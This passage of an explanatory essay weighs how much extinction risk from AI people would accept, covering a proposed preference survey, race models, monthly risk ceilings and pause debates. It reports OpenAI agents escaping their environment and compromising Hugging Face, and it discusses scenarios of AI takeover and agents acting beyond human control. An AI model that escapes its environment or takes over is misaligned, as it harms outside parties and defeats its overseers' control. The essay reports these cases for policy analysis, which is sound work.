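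Many readers mistook the 2% risk Aaronson said he would tolerate for his estimate of how likely AI was to destroy the world. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrected them and then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which he also put at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If new evidence had raised his estimate to 10%, his tolerance could have stayed at 2%, and he would then have had reason to oppose the race.

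A person who accepts a 2% risk for everything AI might bring has not accepted 2% for each new model, because the risks accumulate, as Häggström warned. If each release carries a risk of 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − 0.98^n

| Releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

If five developers each released two models a year, they would reach 35 releases in three and a half years. Keeping the total risk from those releases at 2% would limit each one to a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

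This calculation assumes that each release still carries a 2% risk of catastrophe after all the earlier ones have turned out safe, which might be wrong. If the 2% were instead the chance that all the models shared a flaw that would cause a catastrophe on the first release, a safe first release would rule out the flaw, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But each new model is more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier models may be little evidence that it is safe.

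Someone could also accept a 2% risk repeatedly if every release brought a benefit as large as the first. But Aaronson's benefit is learning the answers to the greatest questions, which people can do only once, so a model that supplied a small part of the answers would justify only a small part of the risk.

### A preference study for the pace of AI

The standards for patient preference studies call for a sample that represents the people who would use the product. The pace of AI development affects everyone, so a study of acceptable AI risk would need to sample the general public in many countries. The United States and Australia, where the polls above took place, have less than 5% of the world's population.

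The survey would also need extra participants from the groups whose interests differ most. Researchers might recruit 400 people with a terminal illness, 400 with a slowly fatal disease, 400 over the age of 75 in fair health, and 400 healthy adults under 40. With 400 people, each group's results would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Hospitals and hospices could help find the sickest participants, who would need a short version that an interviewer could read aloud in ten minutes.

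Each question would offer two courses for the whole world:

| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment for your most likely cause of death arrives in | 3 years | 8 years |
| Healthy life it would add for you | 10 years | 10 years |
| Chance that AI kills everyone in the next 20 years | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that people lose control of AI for good but survive | 2% | 1% |

Extinction and loss of control need separate rows because a person may fear one much more than the other. Both courses carry some risk, since a slower pace would not remove the danger. But a few pairs should include a course with no risk, because people may give up more to cut a risk from 2% to zero than from 10% to 8%.

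Survey questions about the risk of extinction people would accept from AI should cover risks from 0.01% to at least 20%. Most proposed limits for imposing a risk of death on other people are no higher than 0.01%, while some AI researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%. Respondents who accept 20% could then answer follow-up questions at 40%, 60% and 80%, because a dying patient might accept a risk that high. A percentage slider would be too coarse for the lowest risks. The slider in the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) starts at zero and moves in steps of 1%, so a person who thinks extinction has a 0.01% chance must choose between zero and 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

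Half of the participants should first consider a private gamble, in which a treatment would add ten years to their own life but might kill only them. The other half should start with the shared gamble, which might kill everyone. Suppose a woman with a year to live accepts a 60% risk in the private gamble but only 2% in the shared one. The difference would reflect her concern for other people and for the future, which no existing poll has measured.

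The researchers could explain each probability with pictures and familiar risks. For example, a 60-year-old American has about a 1% chance of dying within a year, and about a 0.01% chance of dying in a road accident in that time. To check understanding, a quiz could ask whether 35 releases at 2% each carry a total risk closest to 2%, 50% or 70%. The correct answer is 50%. People who answer 2% have forgotten that risks accumulate, and those who answer 70% have added the risks together.

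A game for real money could further test how well people understand risk. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which participants played 100 rounds with extinction risks of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and lost their whole bonus if they drew the extinction outcome. They spent poorly on reducing those risks. Few people would guess that, at 2.5% a round, a player who did nothing would have only about an 8% chance of lasting all 100 rounds.

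Companies that profit from speed and campaigners who want a slowdown would both have reason to sponsor a study of what risk people say they would accept from AI. The researchers should therefore publish their questions and planned analysis before they start.

### Where the answers would be hard to trust

Patients in a drug survey usually accept that the stated risk came from experts who have a rough idea of the real one. No such experts exist for AI. A respondent who would accept a 5% risk might read that the risk is 1%, privately believe it is 10%, and refuse. The researchers would then record a tolerance below 1% when his true limit is 5%. They could ask everyone for their own estimate at the end and check whether people with the highest estimates refused most often, but this would not fully correct the error.

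The outcomes are also unfamiliar. The multiple sclerosis patients who wanted natalizumab back knew what a relapse was like, but nobody has lived through human extinction or an extra 50 years of healthy old age. People could take "losing control of AI" to mean anything from a faulty thermostat to slavery. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) argues that even the words "risk" and "benefit" depend on culture, so a translated question may not mean quite the same thing in two countries.

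The most serious difficulty is that people might give nearly the same answer about a 1% risk of extinction as about a 0.01% risk. With 8.2 billion people alive, the first means 82 million expected deaths and the second means 820,000. If 50% of participants accepted the higher risk and 55% the lower one, the researchers could not say where the typical person's limit was, because a small change in wording might move the median from 1% to 0.01%.

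Some of those people would be treating both numbers as "small". Others might hold that nobody should gamble with humanity's survival at any odds. The private gamble would help to tell the two groups apart. If a woman accepts a 0.01% risk of dying from her own treatment and refuses a 10% risk, but refuses both when everyone would die, she understands the numbers and is objecting to something else. Officials should take her answer seriously, though it would not give them a number for a risk ceiling.

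Researchers cannot compare the risk people say they would accept from AI with what they do when the choice is real, because no individual gets to choose the pace of AI.

### What the results could settle

People who argue for haste on behalf of those near death assume that the dying would accept more risk of a shared catastrophe than others would. A good study could show whether this is true. Officials would have much less conflict to resolve if dying patients accepted large risks for themselves but wanted the same pace as everyone else out of concern for their children. If they accepted a 30% risk of extinction and healthy people accepted 1%, the conflict would be as sharp as the example of Irene and Sam suggests.

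The results could also replace some of the guesses in economic models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much existential risk is worth taking for faster growth, and finds the answer "extremely sensitive" to how risk-averse people are. At the level of risk aversion the paper considers realistic, its model implies that society should avoid transformative AI in nearly every scenario unless the technology is almost completely safe. A survey could at least narrow the range of plausible values for risk aversion, though answers about longer life might not apply to income.

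Much of the public argument about AI would continue even with better figures on risk tolerance, because people also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on a popular podcast said about AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what, not over values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the analysis may have missed some differences in risk tolerance.

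A preference study would not show how much safer a year's delay would make AI, or when a cure would arrive. It also would not settle whether a dying patient's answer of 30% should count as much as a healthy person's answer of 1%, or whether a majority who accepted a risk could impose it on everyone else. Nearly three in ten people alive today are under 18, and many are too young to answer. Their parents could answer for them, but a dying parent may want a different pace from what would be best for the child.

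## Who sets the pace now, and the limits proposed

There is no study of how much AI risk people would accept, so others have to judge this for them. As of December 2026, the companies that build frontier AI mostly make that judgement.

### Decisions inside the companies

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reports that in August the company paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

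OpenAI itself chose when to stop and when to resume. Staff who warned of danger could not make the company act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Companies also write their own risk thresholds, which mostly describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research, and said in a November securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Sam cannot learn from such a threshold what chance of his death the company considers acceptable. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who refuse to buy the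 shares because of this warning will still bear the risk.

The people who make these decisions may understand both sides of the conflict. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His experience may help him weigh Irene's interests against Sam's, but neither Irene nor Sam chose him to do it.

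### Voluntary promises and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws.

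The accord is nonbinding, according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. These goals concern how companies check their models, and none limits the speed of development or the chance of catastrophe.

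Executives and officials worked out the terms. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Brockman and the heads of Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who met Trump before the announcement. Task force officials and the same six companies attended the December meeting on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. American voters had an indirect say through the president they elected, though most of them tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

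Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limit, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The governments that signed could speak for their own citizens, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

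Three days later, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. If it succeeded, a judge would set the pace after hearing from the parties. Patients like Irene would depend on the companies' lawyers to raise their interests.

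### Why the boldest developer can decide for everyone

Suppose five developers can each launch a dangerous system, and safety research is gradually reducing the risk of catastrophe from 20%. Four would wait until the risk fell to 1%, but the fifth would launch at 10%. Everyone then faces a 10% risk, although the developers' median limit is 1% and their average is 2.8%.

Errors in estimating risk have a similar effect. If all five developers would accept a 1% risk and the true risk is 3%, the one with the lowest estimate will launch first, even if the other four have estimated the risk correctly.

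Competition may also make cautious developers act boldly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to launch an AI system. Let V be the value of the prize, which goes entirely to the first to launch, and π the chance that the system is safe. Launching costs I, and a catastrophe costs each rival D, whoever causes it. The two can expect

Launch first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

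Let the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

Each rival launches if the first amount is larger. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out and leaves πV − I. Suppose the prize is worth 100, launching costs 10 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

| | Catastrophe costs each rival 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each rival 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch first | −20 | −120 |
| Let the rival launch | −100 | −200 |
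| Advantage of launching first | 80 | 80 |
| Neither launches | 0 | 0 |

Both rivals would be better off if neither launched, yet each prefers launching to letting the other do it. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the first column it runs from about 11 to 122. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If a catastrophe is twice as harmful, the upper end rises to 233.

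The result depends on the assumption that waiting cannot prevent a catastrophe, because the rival will launch anyway and just as dangerously. If holding back instead gave a developer a 50% chance of persuading its rival to do the same, waiting would be worth −50 in the first column and −100 in the second. Launching would still be better in the first column, but waiting would be better in the second, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites an earlier model in which players choose before the race begins, and can restrain themselves if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of winning.

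A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals has another reason to hurry. If it believes its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%, launching first is worth 50 more units in the first column and 100 more in the second. The developers most afraid of catastrophe may therefore race hardest. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that rivals follow, but concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

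Tan proposes that rivals share the prize. In the first column, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of it would make both wait until launching was worthwhile for the two of them together. That calculation leaves out everyone else a catastrophe would kill. Tan also suggests making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they launch without independent safety certification.

OpenAI paused twice without waiting for anyone else, which suggests that real companies have more freedom than the rivals in this model. But a company gives up little of its lead in an eleven-day pause, and a year-long pause would be a much harder test of that freedom.

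### Calls for restraint from inside the companies

Many people who work on frontier AI want an outside body to impose limits. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded to the letter with detailed proposals.

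OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. His colleague Dean Ball warned of AI agents that could earn money, buy computing power and operate beyond human control.

The companies' official positions are similar. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should determine the pace, rather than any single laboratory or company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing in June. In November he added five principles for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development.

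In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Even a company that is right about the danger can favour rules that suit it, which is a good reason for someone else to write them.

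### A ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would start with simple measures, such as a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. In the long term, it prefers a limit on each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance, and the government would average their estimates.

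The group derived that figure from a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, that transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The group guesses that regulation could cut the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that risk among three companies over 18 months gives each of them roughly 1% a month.

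A monthly limit can look much smaller than the total risk it allows:

| Time at the limit | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The last row matters because regulation would probably slow development. If companies took 30 months instead of 18 and stayed at the limit throughout, the total risk would be well above the intended 40%.

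The group acknowledges that its limit is "enormously high". US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group's limit of 1% a month allows an hourly risk about 14,000 times as high, for an accident that would kill or disempower everyone. The group argues that even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve when AI is improving so fast.

### Adding a deadline

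A government might want to limit both the danger from advanced AI and the delay in developing it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a government can promise both limits. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Operating a capable model is dangerous, and so is moving to a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The ceiling determines how much of this knowledge the developer needs before building the strongest model, and the deadline determines how long the developer has to acquire it.

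Gan's scenario borrows the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months and 75%. It caps risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows no advance to arrive more than a year late, because a rival could catch up by then. Without safety research, the strongest model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so they need at least about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

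One policy that can keep these limits is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and put the rest into more safety research. This policy works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

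People who are dying now would lose much more than the five-year figure suggests. Customers would get nothing from the developer for the first 30 months, so over two years they would lose all the value. Irene's doctors could not use even the developer's existing models during the year she has left. If research were as productive as Gan assumes, a policy with only 7.5 months of learning first could achieve the same 8% risk and lose only 4.1% of five-year value.

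As Gan stresses, all these results rest on judgements. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The mechanism is more reliable than the 8% figure, because extra time helps only if researchers can use it to develop protection that still works on stronger models.

The monthly ceiling also accounts for less of the reduction in risk than it appears to. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on the total risk would protect Sam more directly.

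### Who chose the number?

The AI Futures Project based its ceiling on what the United States could achieve without falling behind China, and wrote its proposals in "the better part of a week". Gan chose a ceiling that would use up the year it would take a rival to catch up. Neither asked people what they would accept. Both present their figures as examples, but a government that adopted either figure would also be adopting a risk tolerance.

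The next table converts some of the limits from earlier sections into monthly ceilings for three companies over 30 months. It treats each limit as the total risk a person would accept from AI.

| Total risk accepted | Whose limit | Ceiling per company per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | The 70 younger people in the hundred-person example | 1 in 18,000 |
| 1% | More than half of the Australians surveyed would accept | 1 in 9,000 |
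| 5% | The 28 older people in the example | 1 in 1,750 |
| 60% | The two dying people in the example | 1 in 100 |

A ceiling of 1% a month therefore matches the tolerance of the two dying people, but it is 180 times what the 70 younger people would tolerate. Those 70 might still vote for it if the alternative were a 75% risk, but that wouldn't mean they found the remaining risk acceptable.

The choice of assessors matters as much as the number. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 4%. With equal weights, the average is 1.7% and the company must slow down. If officials gave the most worried assessor a weight of 10% and split the rest equally between the other two, the average would be 0.85% and the company could continue.

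### How this differs from drug approval

| | A new drug in the United States | A frontier AI model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The company must show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Developers need no federal finding of safety before training or release |
| Independent review | FDA staff examine the evidence | Companies promise to hire auditors |
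| Power to stop it | The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval | Mainly the company, unless a court intervenes |

State laws fill part of the gap. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also recommends regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

Even mandatory testing might not give a government the FDA's power to block a product. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would evaluate models before release but could not stop their release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The FDA also has target dates, but if it misses one, the company must still wait for approval before selling the drug.

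A check before release may also come too late for AI, because a model can cause harm while it is being developed in a way that a stored drug cannot. OpenAI's agents, for example, compromised another company during development. Withdrawal is also less dependable than it is for drugs, because a government can order a company to switch off a model but may be unable to recover stolen copies. An AI regulator would therefore need powers over training and internal use that the FDA has little need for in a drug company's laboratory.

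### Objections to a pause

Some critics expect companies to evade any pause, for example by passing off work on stronger models as safety research. The AI Futures Project agrees that a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart, so it would require companies to publish their compulsory safety work. A company that cheated would then be doing research that helped its rivals. Auditors inside each company could check how it used its computing power. Developers could still prepare training data and find more efficient ways to run existing models, so a pause would probably slow progress without stopping it.

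Bessent and others fear that China would overtake the United States during a pause, and this objection is harder to answer. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States paused, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could use some of that year for safety work and speed up again if China came close.

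This reply supports a short pause much better than a long one, because the United States can use up its lead only once. The group thinks an agreement with China could provide years or even decades of extra time. Racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies cannot yet protect their systems from theft by a foreign government.

A slowdown can also increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, using limits on computing power to lengthen development by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would operate each dangerous model for longer. Governments could lift the limits gradually to guard against the sudden leap that Bostrom fears after a pause, but no measure would make a pause worthwhile if researchers learned nothing useful during it.

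Bostrom warned that a temporary halt might become permanent, and a strict ceiling could have that effect without anyone intending it. If a ceiling delays development by 12 months when safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, it delays development by 25 months when the research is half as productive, and by 52 months when it is a quarter as productive. The delay would harm people who fell ill in the meantime.

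A law could prevent this by expiring on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it. But if safety research went badly, the risk would still be above the ceiling on that date. Ending the pause would break the government's promise to people like Sam, and extending it would break its promise to patients waiting for a cure. Legislators would need to decide in advance which promise to keep.
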